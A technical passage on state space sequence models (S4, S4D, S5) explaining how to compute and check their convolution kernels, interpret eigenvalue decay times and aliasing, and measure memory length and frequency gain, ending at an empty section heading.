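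There is now an inverse to compute at each root instead of a power at each lag. It involves the discretized A, but substituting the bilinear rule turns it into an inverse involving A_c:

K̂(z) = (2 / (1 + z)) C̃ (g I − A_c)^{-1} B_c, with g = (2/Δ) (1 − z) / (1 + z)

This substitution works because the bilinear rule is a ratio of two linear terms. The exponential in the zero-order hold does not simplify the same way.

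The matrix to invert is (g I − Λ) + P Q*, a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one term. The Woodbury identity expresses the inverse of such a sum through the inverse of the diagonal part alone, and inverting a diagonal matrix only means dividing by its entries. Every product then reduces to a sum of the form

S(a, b) = Σ_n a_n b_n / (g − Λ_n)

and the generating function needs four of them:

K̂(z) = (2 / (1 + z)) [ S(C̃, B_c) − S(C̃, P) S(Q̄, B_c) / (1 + S(Q̄, P)) ]

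The fractions 1/(g − Λ_n), one for each root and mode, form a Cauchy matrix, for which fast and numerically stable multiplication algorithms exist. This method takes a number of operations roughly proportional to N + L, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with N²L for repeated multiplication by a full A.

Anyone reimplementing the algorithm has to handle z = −1, which is one of the roots whenever L is even. The formula divides by zero there, although K̂ has the finite value (Δ/2) C̃ B_c. An undefined value at that root would make the kernel undefined at every lag after the inverse FFT.

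Conjugate pairs also need more care in S4 than in S4D. S4D's modes don't interact, so its code can sum over half of them and double the real part at the end. In S4, the P Q* term links every mode to every other, including the conjugates not stored in the file, so the plain version of the Cauchy function in *s4.py* adds those conjugates inside each sum S, before the Woodbury formula combines the sums. Running the whole calculation on half of the modes and doubling the result gives a different kernel.

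S4 needs the fast algorithm because training recomputes the kernel after every update. An analyst needs the kernel only once and can compute it more simply, by restoring the missing conjugates, building the full matrix Λ − P Q*, discretizing it with the bilinear rule, and then repeatedly multiplying B by A, recording C A^k B each time. Rush and Karamcheti's tutorial includes a short function for the discretization. For N = 64 and 16,384 steps, this takes about 67 million multiplications per channel, which a laptop can easily do. The result can also be used as an independent check on the fast algorithm. However, this method requires C, and an S4 checkpoint may contain C̃ instead.

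### The truncation factor in S4's stored output vector

The S4 code in lrnnx is a modified version of the original implementation. On the first forward pass, it computes C̃ for the maximum sequence length and writes it over C. Training then adjusts C̃ directly. A stored number, l_kernel, records the length L and stays at zero until the replacement. If a longer sequence arrives, the code multiplies C̃ by I + A^L and doubles the stored length. The product is C (I − A^{2L}), the correct C̃ for length 2L.

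To run the layer as a recurrence, the code has to undo the factor by solving C (I − A^L) = C̃ for C, using l_kernel for L and the trained A. An analyst should do the same whenever l_kernel is not zero. Some other implementations learn C̃ from the start and keep L only in the configuration, where it is easier to miss.

Using C̃ as if it were C gives K_k − K_{k+L} instead of K_k, which multiplies each mode by 1 − λ^L. For L = 1,000, a mode with λ = 0.99 loses 0.004 percent of its weight, one with λ = 0.999 loses 37 percent, and one with λ = 0.9999 loses 90 percent. The kernel still looks plausible, and its early, fast-changing part is nearly right, but its slowest modes are almost gone, so someone studying the layer's memory would badly underestimate it. The opposite mistake, using C in place of C̃ in the fast algorithm, divides each mode by 1 − λ^L and exaggerates the slow modes.

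Recovering C is sensitive to rounding errors when a mode barely decays over L steps. At λ = 0.99999 and L = 1,000, the factor 1 − λ^L is about 0.01, so solving for C magnifies rounding errors in that mode about 100 times. Double precision still leaves plenty of accurate digits.

### S5: a matrix at every lag

Because S5 uses one system for all H channels, its kernel is an H × H matrix at each lag. With P state numbers, B is a P × H matrix and C is H × P, and the kernel is

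K_k = C Λ^k B

Here Λ is the discretized diagonal matrix, with eigenvalues λ_n. The entry in row i and column j is Σ_n C_in λ_n^k B_nj. This is the S4D sum with separate mode weights for each pair of channels. All pairs share the same eigenvalues and therefore decay times. Smith and colleagues also give each state component its own Δ, whereas S4 has one per channel.

Suppose an S5 layer has two channels and one state number, with λ = 0.9, B = (1, 0.5) and C = (1, −2). Its kernel is

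K_k = 0.9^k × [1, 0.5; −2, −1]

Adding 1 to the first channel raises that channel's output k steps later by 0.9^k and lowers the second channel's output by 2 × 0.9^k. In S4 both off-diagonal entries would be zero. Smith and colleagues make the comparison by treating a whole S4 layer as one large system with HN state numbers, whose matrices consist of separate blocks, one for each channel. An edit to one S4 channel reaches the others only in the mixing layer, after the GELU, so the kernel alone cannot predict its effect on them. In S5 the kernel predicts these effects exactly, up to the layer's activation function. (The direct term D is diagonal in S5, so it does not carry anything between channels.)

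With 256 channels and 16,384 steps, the full set of matrices contains about 1.07 billion numbers, or 4.3 gigabytes in single precision. To predict the effect of editing one channel, an analyst needs only that channel's column of each matrix, which reduces the data by a factor of 256.

S5's code never forms these matrices. It computes the states with a parallel scan, which represents each step as a pair (a, b), meaning multiply the state by a and then add b. Applying (a_1, b_1) and then (a_2, b_2) is equivalent to applying (a_2 a_1, a_2 b_1 + b_2), so the program can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The scan does the arithmetic in a different order from the recurrence but computes the same function, so the kernel is the same. If the input is a unit impulse on channel j, the state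 k steps later is Λ^k times column j of B, and multiplying by C gives column j of K_k.

When Smith and colleagues apply S5 to irregularly sampled data, they give the scan a different Λ at each step, so the layer no longer has a fixed kernel.

Whether S5 uses the factor of 2 also depends on the implementation. The lrnnx version doubles the real part if the model stores only one member of each conjugate pair, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The layer remains linear for real inputs because taking the real part is a linear operation over the real numbers.

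### The impulse test

One can check a computed kernel by running the trained layer on an impulse and comparing the output with the kernel. Isolating the layer for this test requires reading its output before the activation function and switching dropout off.

The first test is to feed in a 1 at step 0 and zeros afterwards. The outputs should be K_0 + D, K_1, K_2 and so on. For S4 and S4D, one run with an impulse on every channel tests all the kernels, because the channels don't interact. In S5, an impulse on channel j gives only column j of each kernel matrix, so a complete test takes H runs, which can be batched.

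The next test uses a non-zero background. The layer runs on a random sequence, then on the same sequence with 1 added at some later step. The difference between the two outputs should be the same kernel, shifted to the step of the change. The final test uses a large impulse, such as 1,000, and divides the measured difference by 1,000.

The later runs detect nonlinearities that the first can miss. If the analyst accidentally includes a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the kernel is positive everywhere, the test passes for any positive impulse on a background of zeros. Only a background that makes some outputs negative reveals the ReLU. A tanh is nearly linear for small signals, so it can pass the first test if the kernel values are around 0.01, but an impulse of 1,000 saturates it. GELU is the most misleading case because it roughly halves values near zero, turning 0.01 into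 0.00504, which looks like a missing factor of 2. An impulse of 1,000 raises the value entering GELU from 0.01 to 10, which GELU leaves almost unchanged, whereas a real factor-of-2 error would remain at every impulse size.

Exact equality is too much to ask of floating-point arithmetic. Gu, Karamcheti and Rush's own test compares the convolution with the recurrence for 16 steps and allows differences of about one part in 10,000. Rounding in single precision introduces a relative error of up to about 6 × 10^-8 in λ, and raising λ to the power k multiplies this error by k. At lag 10,000 a correct kernel can therefore be off by 6 parts in 10,000 of whatever remains of that mode. FFTs add noise that depends on the largest values in the calculation, so it can swamp the kernel's tail. It makes more sense to compare the error with the kernel's largest value than to take a percentage at each lag.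 (On a background, the relevant scale is the largest output.)

If the discrepancy shrinks by many orders of magnitude when both calculations switch to double precision, it was due to rounding, but if it hardly changes, there is a mistake in the extraction. In double precision, the error in λ^k at lag 10,000 falls to about 10^-12, so agreement to nine or ten digits is a reasonable requirement for most layers. Fast GPU routines may not support double precision, but *s4.py* includes plain versions of its Cauchy and Vandermonde functions that do not depend on them.

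### Recognizing extraction errors

| Mistake | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong discretization rule | Close agreement at short lags, then oscillations that drift apart |
| Missing factor of 2 | Kernel values half as large as measured at every lag, apart from D |
| C̃ used as C | Fast modes right, slow modes wrong and usually too small |
| D left out | A difference at lag 0 only |
| Circular wrap-around | Agreement for an impulse at step 0, but a predicted response before a later impulse |
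| Backward kernel left out | A measured response before the impulse that the prediction lacks |

The discretization error is easy to make because *s4.py* uses the bilinear rule by default for S4 but the zero-order hold for S4D. The wrong rule can change a mode's frequency as well as its decay. For a mode with A_c = −1/2 + 10πi and Δ = 0.01, the two rules give initial values within about one percent of each other, but their phases separate by 0.0025 radians per step. After 200 steps, when the mode has shrunk by a factor of e, they are about 29 degrees apart. Documentation doesn't always make clear which rule applies. One page for lrnnx lists S5 among the models that use the zero-order hold by default, while another recommends the bilinear rule for it.

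The D term is large enough to matter. The tutorial code initializes every D to 1, and S5 draws its initial D values from a standard normal distribution, so D can easily exceed K_0 at lag 0.

Using FFTs to apply the kernel to an edit can cause wrap-around. Multiplying two transforms of length L gives a circular convolution, in which any response that runs past the end of the sequence reappears at the beginning. In the example with kernel 0.5, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645, an impulse at the last of four steps should give 0, 0, 0, 0.5, but the circular version gives 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645, 0.5. Adding L zeros to both the kernel and the input before the transform, then discarding the second half of the result, prevents this. The error does not appear for an impulse at step 0, because the response ends where the sequence does, so the test needs at least one impulse near the end.

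In a bidirectional layer, such as those in CodeSSM, a response before the impulse is correct. Gu and colleagues also used a bidirectional model in the S4D paper, to classify images. If K^f is the forward kernel and K^b the backward one, adding δ at step s changes the output at step t by

K^f_{t-s} δ for t > s, and K^b_{s-t} δ for t < s

At t = s the change includes K^f_0 δ and Dδ. It also includes K^b_0 δ unless the implementation starts the backward kernel one step earlier in the sequence, as some do, in which case the subscript for t < s becomes s − t − 1. Testing the layer with an impulse in the middle of the sequence shows which convention the code uses.

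The backward kernel is easy to overlook in *s4.py* because it has no name of its own. The code returns an array of kernels whose first dimension is called "channels", separate from the H channels of the model. Depending on the model's configuration, a size of 2 in that dimension means either a forward and a backward kernel, or two forward kernels that give each input channel two outputs.

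## Reading decay times from the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of A determine how fast each mode fades and whether it oscillates. They can be a shorter summary of a layer than its kernel, which can run to thousands of numbers per channel. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) treats the set of decay rates as what limits how far back a fixed-size state can reach. But the kernel also depends on the mode weights, and an analyst who ignores them can overestimate or underestimate the layer's memory.

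### Decay time, half-life and period

Write a discrete eigenvalue as λ = r e^{iΩ}, where r is its magnitude and Ω its angle in radians. Over k steps the layer multiplies the mode by

λ^k = r^k e^{iΩk}

The first factor, r^k, shrinks the mode and the second rotates it. Setting r^k to 1/e gives the decay time τ = −1/ln r, and setting it to 1/2 gives the half-life, τ ln 2 ≈ 0.69 τ. A full rotation takes 2π/|Ω| steps.

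| Eigenvalue | Decay time (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Period (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1 | none |
| 0.9 | 9.49 | 6.58 | none |
| −0.9 | 9.49 | 6.58 | 2 |
| 0.8 + 0.4i | 8.96 | 6.21 | 13.6 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 692.8 | none |

A mode with a real eigenvalue can only decay or flip sign, while one with a complex eigenvalue also rotates, so it can respond to periodic structure in the input. *Symmetry in Time* (2026) lists S4 and S4D among the models with complex eigenvalues and Mamba-1 among those with real ones.

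For slow modes, the decay time τ is close to 1/(1 − r). *Naju* (2026), which introduces a recurrent model with a learned retention factor, gives the example of a factor of 0.999, where 36.8 percent of a stored contribution remains after 1,000 steps and 13.5 percent after 2,000. Some of the contribution therefore remains after the decay time has passed. When r is near 1, rounding it can change τ greatly. A magnitude printed as 0.999 could be anything from 0.9985 to 0.9995, which puts τ anywhere between 666 and 2,000 steps, so it is better to report τ itself.

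If the continuous-time eigenvalue is −α + iω, the zero-order hold gives λ = exp(−αΔ + iωΔ), and so

τ = 1/(αΔ), period = 2π/(|ω|Δ)

The bilinear rule gives nearly the same values for slow modes, but it lengthens the decay time of fast oscillations by a factor of about 1 + (ωΔ/2)². In the earlier example with ω = 31π and Δ = 0.1, this factor is 24.7, so a decay time of 20 steps becomes 494.

The initialization in that example, with eigenvalues −1/2 + iπn, is called S4D-Lin. Under the zero-order hold, every mode in an untrained channel has the same decay time of 2/Δ steps, which falls from 2,000 to 20 as Δ rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The modes differ only in frequency. Mode n has a period of 2/(nΔ) steps, so it makes n rotations per decay time at any Δ.

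This coupling can determine whether a model learns at all. S4D-Lin originally failed on Path-X, the path-finding task with 16,384 pixels. In *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, Solozabal and colleagues reached 96.0 percent accuracy with it by raising the upper limit on the initial Δ from 0.01 to 0.1. This lowered the shortest decay time from 200 steps to 20, while the longest stayed at 20,000. They raised the limit to include a period that matches the image rows. Each row is 128 pixels long, and the slowest oscillating mode has a period of 128 steps when Δ is about 0.016, which is above the old limit.

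### Aliasing

Under the zero-order hold, a mode rotates by ωΔ per step. Rotations that differ by a whole turn give the same discrete eigenvalue, so a mode with |ωΔ| above π behaves exactly like a slower one. Solozabal and colleagues give |ωΔ| < π as the condition that rules out this aliasing.

In S4D-Lin with 32 stored modes (n = 0 to 31) and Δ = 0.1, mode n rotates by 0.1πn per step. Mode 10 rotates by π, so it flips sign at each step. Mode 11 rotates by 1.1π, which is equivalent to −0.9π, so in a real-valued kernel it is indistinguishable from mode 9. Mode 20 makes a full turn every step, so its eigenvalue is the real number 0.951, the same as that of mode 0. The 32 modes have only 11 distinct frequencies, and for any C the kernel equals 0.951^k times a pattern that repeats every 20 steps.

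Mode 31 aliases unless Δ is below 1/31, or about 0.032. With S4's initial distribution of Δ, about a quarter of the channels start above that limit.

Aliasing doesn't change the decay time, because r = exp(−αΔ) does not depend on ω. It causes an error only when computing the period from ω. The angle of the discrete eigenvalue, taken between −π and π, gives the correct period. The bilinear rule doesn't alias, but it compresses all high frequencies into angles just below π.

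### Mode weights and cancellation

The kernel of a diagonal layer is K_k = Σ_n w_n λ_n^k, so a mode's effect on the output depends on its weight as well as its decay time. Suppose a layer has one mode with λ = 0.9 and weight 1, and another with λ = 0.999 and weight 0.001. The slow mode has a decay time of about 1,000 steps, but it contributes only 0.1 percent of the kernel at lag 0 and doesn't overtake the fast mode until lag 67, when both are below 0.1 percent of the kernel's initial value. Changing the input at one step would therefore reveal almost nothing of the slow mode.

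If the input instead rises by 1 and stays there, the output eventually rises by the sum of the kernel, Σ w_n/(1 − λ_n). The fast mode contributes 10 and the slow one 1, so the slow mode accounts for 9 percent of the final response even though it is practically invisible in the kernel plot. Solozabal and colleagues score each mode by |w_n|²/(1 − |λ_n|)², the square of the largest factor by which it can amplify a steady oscillation. The score is 100 for the fast mode and 1 for the slow one, which reflects their importance far better than the decay times do.

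However, scoring each mode separately cannot account for cancellation between modes. Modes with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98 and weights 1 and −1 give K_k = 0.99^k − 0.98^k. This kernel is zero at lag 0 and peaks at lag 69 with a value of 0.25, although the modes' decay times are 99.5 and 49.5 steps. In the aliased S4D-Lin channel, modes 0 and 20 share an eigenvalue, so the kernel depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 5 and −5 would make both modes look important, although together they contribute nothing.

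These weights describe interventions on the input. A direct edit to the hidden state does not pass through B, so editing a mode with B_n = 0 can have a large and lasting effect, even though that mode never responds to input and is missing from the kernel.

### Growth before decay

When A is not diagonal, the modes may not even exist as separate directions. Take

A = [0.9, 1; 0, 0.9], B = (0, 1), C = (1, 0)

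Both eigenvalues are 0.9, with a decay time of 9.5 steps. An input enters the second state number, which feeds the first at every step, and only the first reaches the output. Multiplying out the powers of A gives

K_k = k × 0.9^{k−1}

The kernel starts at 0, peaks at 3.87 at lags 9 and 10, and falls to 1/e of that peak by lag 30. Someone who read the decay time as the duration of the effect would expect most of the effect to be gone around lags 9 and 10, when it is largest.

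Matrices like this one are non-normal, meaning they have no complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A diagonal layer can produce almost the same kernel through cancellation. If the second eigenvalue is 0.91 instead of 0.9, A has two separate modes, and the kernel is 100 × 0.91^k − 100 × 0.9^k, which peaks at 4.07. Each weight is about 25 times as large as that peak in magnitude. Large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring eigenvalues therefore suggest that neither mode is informative alone.

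### The HiPPO eigenvalues

S4's initial matrix combines both problems. With rows and columns numbered from 0, Gu and colleagues give its entries in *How to Train Your HiPPO* as

−√((2n+1)(2k+1)) for n > k, −(n+1) for n = k, and 0 for n < k

The matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries −1, −2, …, −N. But the stored diagonal factor Λ holds only the eigenvalues of the normal part, which all start with real part −1/2.

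The case N = 2 shows the difference. The matrix is

A_c = [−1, 0; −√3, −2]

and with P = (√(1/2), √(3/2)), adding the rank-one matrix P Pᵀ gives the normal part

[−1/2, √3/2; −√3/2, −1/2]

whose eigenvalues are −1/2 ± 0.87i. With Δ = 0.01, someone who read decay times from Λ would report 200 steps for both modes and an oscillation with a period of about 726 steps. The actual layer has decay times of 100 and 50 steps and does not oscillate. For N = 64 and Δ = 0.001, Λ suggests 2,000 steps for every mode, while the actual decay times run from 1,000 down to about 16.

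The slowest HiPPO mode has a decay time of 1/Δ, half that of S4D-Lin. The 1/Δ value agrees with the rule in *How to Train Your HiPPO* that S4's initial range of Δ covers dependencies with expected lengths of 10 to 1,000 steps.

*Memory Determines Learning Direction* (Guan, Kubota and colleagues, 2025) confuses the two sets of eigenvalues when it describes S4D-Lin and another diagonal initialization, S4D-Inv, as approximations to the eigenvalues of the HiPPO matrices. This is wrong for the HiPPO matrix in S4, which has eigenvalues −1 to −N, because every eigenvalue in both initializations has real part −1/2. The paper's argument that S4 and S4D are equivalent requires equal eigenvalues, so it applies to a diagonal layer with eigenvalues −1 to −N but not to S4D-Lin or S4D-Inv.

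The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is a quick check because it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. For N = 64 it is −2,080 for the full HiPPO matrix and −32 for Λ. The individual eigenvalues of a trained S4 layer are harder to find. The huge entries in the matrix that diagonalizes HiPPO also make some eigenvalues so sensitive that double-precision rounding errors can change them substantially. It is safer to compute the kernel and measure how fast it decays.

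Even correct eigenvalues would explain little about S4's impulse response at initialization, because the exponential terms in it largely cancel. Gu and colleagues prove that state number n responds to an impulse as L_n(e^{−t}) e^{−t}, where L_n is a Legendre polynomial. This expands to a weighted sum of e^{−t}, e^{−2t} and so on up to e^{−(n+1)t}. For n = 10, apart from a common scale factor, the polynomial stays between −1 and 1, but its coefficients alternate in sign and reach 2.3 million in magnitude.

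### A precise delay from modes that never decay

The delay task tests memory directly. *How to Train Your HiPPO* uses a 4,000-step noise signal as input, and the layer has to output the value from 1,000 steps earlier. The ideal kernel is 1 at lag 1,000 and 0 everywhere else. Solozabal and colleagues ran this task on a single system with 1,024 modes and fixed all real parts at zero, so every eigenvalue had magnitude 1 and an infinite decay time.

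S4D-Lin can produce the required spike if Δ = 2/1,000. Mode n then rotates by 2πn/1,000 per step, so every mode is back at its starting angle after 1,000 steps. With weights of 1 and a factor of 2 for the conjugates, the kernel at lag 1,000 is 2 × 1,024 = 2,048. At lags 1 to 999, the modes point in different directions and nearly cancel, leaving at most 48. Each mode oscillates without decaying, and the lag comes from the alignment of all of them, so a list of decay times would not reveal it.

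The proof doesn't account for the fact that, without decay, this kernel repeats every 1,000 steps. Spikes as high as the one at lag 1,000 therefore also appear at lags 0, 2,000 and 3,000, all within the sequence. No choice of C can remove them. D can cancel the spike at lag 0, but a layer with exactly these eigenvalues would still add unwanted copies of the input delayed by 2,000 and 3,000 steps, unless training changed the frequencies or Δ.

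At Δ = 0.003 the kernel repeats every 667 steps, so a response at lag 1,000 also appears near lag 333. Solozabal and colleagues found a distorted kernel at this value of Δ. Gu and colleagues had seen similar sensitivity to Δ in S4-FouT, a variant of S4 built on Fourier functions. With A and B trainable, its root-mean-square error was 0.008 when Δ started at 0.002, but 0.14 when Δ started at 0.001 and 0.13 when it started at 0.004. Random guessing gives an error of 0.43.

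Their results also show that a layer can produce a lag longer than any of its decay times. At Δ = 0.002 the slowest HiPPO mode decays in 500 steps, but S4 with A and B frozen still reduced the error on the 1,000-step delay to 0.24.

### Exponential tails and the curse of memory

Cancellation can reshape a kernel, but it cannot stop the kernel from eventually decaying exponentially. For any stable layer with a finite state, and any ρ below 1 that exceeds the largest eigenvalue magnitude, there is a constant M with

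|K_k| ≤ M ρ^k

In a diagonal layer, M can be the sum of |w_n|, and ρ can equal the largest |λ_n|. Non-normal growth only raises M. For example, the kernel k × 0.9^{k−1} satisfies the bound with ρ = 0.95 and M = 7.6.

Some targets fade more slowly than any exponential. At lag 20,000, the power law 1/(k+1)^1.1 is still 1.9 × 10^-5, whereas a mode with weight 1 and a decay time of 1,000 steps has dropped to 2 × 10^-9. Over a limited range, a sum of several modes can follow such a curve closely. Song (2026) proves in *The Cost of Long Memory* that when the ideal forecast weights the past by a power law with exponent above 1, the extra forecast error with r state numbers falls roughly as e^{−c√r}, for some constant c. The required state therefore grows with the square of the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so reducing the error from 10^-2 to 10^-4 takes about four times as many modes. That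 growth is modest for a layer with 64 state numbers per channel, although the result does not guarantee that training will find the right modes.

Training has its own difficulty, called the curse of memory. In *StableSSM*, Wang and Li (2023) studied which targets increasingly large models can approximate stably, meaning that the error vanishes as the state dimension grows and changes only gradually when the weights shift slightly. They proved that real diagonal layers with bounded weights and states, when they store the eigenvalues directly as weights, can stably approximate only targets with exponentially decaying memory. Targets with slower decay push the continuous-time eigenvalues towards zero, where a small shift can make one positive, so that its mode grows instead of fading.

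The remedy is to store a number w and use f(w) as the eigenvalue. If a shift in the stored number changes a mode from e^{−at} to e^{−bt}, the area between the curves is |1/a − 1/b|. Wang and Li multiply this area by a, which gives |1 − a/b|. If the model stores the rate a itself and a shift of β lowers it, the result is β/(a − β), which grows without bound as a approaches β. If the model stores ln a, as S4D does, the same shift multiplies the rate by e^{−β}, and the result is e^β − 1 for every a. Wang and Li call f a stable reparameterization when a bound of this kind holds for all w and goes to zero with β.

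A mode with a decay time of 1,000 steps has a decay rate of 0.001 per step. If the layer stores this rate directly, lowering it by 0.0005 doubles the decay time, and lowering it by 0.001 removes the decay. If the layer stores the logarithm of the rate instead, shifting the stored value by 0.1 changes any decay time by about 10 percent.

Stable reparameterization lets training reach slowly decaying kernels more reliably, but it doesn't add any new kernels, and a layer with a finite state still has an exponential tail. Wang and Li also derived a form for discrete eigenvalues, λ = 1 − 1/(w² + 0.5), that keeps the gradient bound proportional to w. In a layer that uses this form, a stored value of w = 10 gives λ = 0.990 and a decay time of about 100 steps.

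Their experiments support reparameterization much more strongly than they support this particular form. On handwritten digits, direct storage failed numerically at all but the three lowest learning rates, where the test loss stayed at about 2.30, the level of guessing among ten classes. The exponential form reduced the loss to 0.024 at its best learning rate, and the new form reduced it to 0.023. At ten times that rate, the loss was 0.089 with the new form and averaged 0.87 with the exponential one. On the Long Range Arena, a set of long-sequence tasks that includes Path-X, the new form averaged 86.5 percent and the exponential one 86.1, though the new form was slightly worse on two of the six tasks.

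### What a set of eigenvalues allows the state to hold

The memory function lets us compare sets of eigenvalues without choosing mode weights. For random, independent inputs, it measures how well a linear readout, fitted separately for each delay, can reconstruct the input at that delay from the current state. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and the values over all delays add up to at most N. A one-number state with eigenvalue λ has the memory function (1 − λ²) λ^{2k} at delay k. For λ = 0.9 this starts at 0.19, and for λ = 0.99 it starts at 0.02 but lasts about ten times longer. Both add up to 1 over all delays, so the state with longer memory gives a less accurate reconstruction of recent inputs.

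Guan and colleagues compared five sets of 32 eigenvalues: S4D-Lin, S4D-Inv, the eigenvalues of random matrices, evenly spaced real values, and complex pairs with evenly spaced magnitudes. S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv held information longest. However, they mention a delay of 100 steps as one where S4D-Inv's initial memory is zero, although its modes have a decay time of 200 steps at the Δ of 0.01 in their example. Even when they decay slowly, 32 modes can be too few to distinguish 100 separate inputs.

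Anyone repeating the calculation should simulate the states and fit the readouts rather than use the closed formula. For S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv, the matrix in that formula is so close to singular that the computed values fell far outside the range from 0 to 1.

They then trained S4D on the six Long Range Arena tasks, with the eigenvalues either trainable or fixed at their initial values, using six random seeds each. For both S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv, the worst run was better with fixed eigenvalues on every task except ListOps, which involves evaluating nested arithmetic expressions. On Path-X, S4D-Lin scored 92.2 to 93.3 percent with fixed eigenvalues and 91.2 to 92.6 percent with trainable ones. Fixed, evenly spaced real eigenvalues gave only 50.4 to 66.9 percent, where guessing gives 50. The choice of eigenvalues therefore matters, but a layer can learn these tasks without training its decay times.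 The decay times of such a layer are evidence of its initialization, not of what the task required.

The memory function has a similar limitation because it refits the readout for every delay, whereas a trained layer has a single C. Two layers with the same S4D-Lin eigenvalues can have identical memory functions even if one layer's kernel spans 1,000 steps and the other's almost vanishes after five.

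## Measuring how much memory a trained kernel holds and uses

Analysts have to measure a trained layer's kernel to find out which kind it is. They use several summary numbers, some based on lags and others on frequencies, and these can give opposite impressions of the same layer. Even a correct memory length describes only how far back a kernel reaches. Separate experiments must test whether the trained network relies on those distant inputs and whether the task requires them.

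### Memory length and peak lag

A kernel's energy is the sum of its squared values over all lags. The effective memory length is the lag at which the running sum from lag 0 reaches a chosen share of that energy, such as 99 percent. For a single real mode with eigenvalue magnitude r, the share of energy remaining after the first n values is r^{2n}, so reaching 99 percent takes about 2.3 decay times. A mode with λ = 0.99 has a decay time of 99.5 steps and reaches 99 percent at lag 229.

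If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the input from k steps ago contributes K_k² times that variance to the output's variance. But real inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, are rarely independent. When an input stays high for a long time, many small kernel values of the same sign add up, and the absolute values |K_k| are a better guide than the squares. If no input exceeds 1 in magnitude, ignoring every lag from M onward changes an output by at most the sum of |K_k| over those lags.

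Using absolute values instead of squares can change the memory length a hundredfold. The earlier example of a strong fast mode and a weak slow one, 0.9^k + 0.001 × 0.999^k, has 99 percent of its energy by lag 22 but 99 percent of its absolute sum only by lag 2,206. A reported memory length therefore needs to include the share used, whether it refers to squares or absolute values, and the number of kernel values computed. A kernel computed for 1,000 steps cannot have a measured memory length above 999, however slowly it decays.

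Leaving out D can also mislead. If the kernel is 0.05 × 0.99^k and D is 1, the kernel alone has a memory length of 229, but 90 percent of the energy in the layer's whole response, including D, is at lag 0.

The peak lag is the lag with the largest |K_k|, where an input change has its strongest effect. It can be far from the memory length. The earlier kernel 0.99^k − 0.98^k peaks at lag 69 but doesn't reach 99 percent of its energy until lag 315. If a kernel has several peaks, as kernels trained on images often do, it is better to list them all.

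An S4D layer with 128 channels usually has 128 kernels and so 128 memory lengths. The median describes a typical channel, while the maximum may come from one channel that the rest of the network does not use. A long kernel after training may be left over from initialization, so it also helps to measure the same layer before training. With S4's initial range of Δ, half of the channels in an untrained S4D-Lin layer have decay times above 200 steps.

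### Frequency and gain

The other common measures describe how the layer responds to oscillating inputs. If the input is a steady oscillation with f cycles per step, the output settles into an oscillation at the same frequency, scaled by the gain

G(f) = |Σ_k K_k e^{−2πifk}|

Frequency runs from 0, for a constant input, to 0.5, for an input that changes sign at every step. A Fourier transform of the kernel gives the gain at evenly spaced frequencies in one calculation.

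| Measure | Definition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant frequency | The f at which G(f) is largest | The oscillation that the layer amplifies most |
| Spectral centroid | Σ f G(f) / Σ G(f) | The average frequency, weighted by gain |
| Low-to-high frequency ratio | The sum of G(f) over the lowest 10 percent of frequencies, divided by the sum over the highest 40 percent | The balance between slow and fast oscillations |
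| H-infinity norm | The largest value of G(f) | The strongest amplification at any frequency |

The H-infinity norm measures a system's largest possible gain, regardless of how long its memory lasts. The kernel 0.9^k has a norm of 10, and so does a kernel with the value 10 at lag 0 and zeros afterwards. Solozabal and colleagues use the square of this norm as their score, so a system with a tenth of another's gain gets a hundredth of the other's score.

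Gain also affects which patterns a layer learns easily. *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models* (Chen and Chen, 2025) treats the outputs of a time-invariant layer as features for a regression. It shows that, for long sequences of uncorrelated inputs, the squared gain at a frequency determines how strongly the regression favours patterns at that frequency, and that the regression needs fewer examples to learn the patterns it favours. This is a good reason to measure gain, but it doesn't directly show how many steps the layer remembers.

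### Why low-pass does not mean long-range

A low-pass kernel amplifies slow oscillations more than fast ones, and a high-pass kernel does the opposite. People often interpret low-pass as long-range and high-pass as short-range. Wu and colleagues use this interpretation in SSM-Interpret, their method for classifying kernels. It classifies a kernel as low-pass if its centroid is below about 0.16, high-pass if it is above about 0.33, and band-pass in between. It also uses the low-to-high ratio, with values far above 10 indicating low-pass and values far below 1 indicating high-pass.

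Five simple kernels show how poorly these measures track memory:

| Kernel | Dominant frequency | Centroid | Low-to-high ratio | Lag containing 99% of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^k | 0 | 0.09 | 6 | 229 |
| (−0.99)^k | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 229 |
| Three-step average: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1, all divided by 64 | 0 | 0.10 | 38 | 5 |
| 1 at lag 1,000, zero elsewhere | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1,000 |

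The kernels 0.99^k and (−0.99)^k differ only in sign at odd lags. They have the same decay time and memory length, but the first is low-pass and the second is high-pass. The three-step average has its largest gain at frequency 0 and no memory beyond three steps. Its low-to-high ratio is too small for SSM-Interpret's low-pass class, but the smooth seven-step kernel meets both low-pass criteria. The kernel 0.99^k fails the ratio test, although its memory is more than 40 times as long as the seven-step kernel's, because its abrupt start at lag 0 spreads some of the gain over high frequencies.

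A kernel whose only nonzero value is a 1 at lag 1,000 has a gain of 1 at every frequency, as does a kernel whose only nonzero value is a 1 at lag 0. The delay changes only the phase, which is the timing of the output oscillation relative to the input, and gain does not include phase. A measure based on gain alone therefore cannot distinguish a layer that copies the current input from one that copies the input from 1,000 steps ago.

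The common reading works for a single mode with a positive real eigenvalue, since slower decay always lowers the centroid. With the complex eigenvalues in S4D, slower decay need not lower it. The width of a peak in the gain still reflects decay, and Solozabal and colleagues explain that slower decay produces a narrower peak. For λ = 0.99, the gain drops to 71 percent of its maximum within 0.0016 cycles per step of the peak. The same holds for λ = −0.99, although its peak is at frequency 0.5 instead of 0. But anyone who can compute the gain already has the kernel and can read the memory length directly from it.

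### Reach, reliance and need

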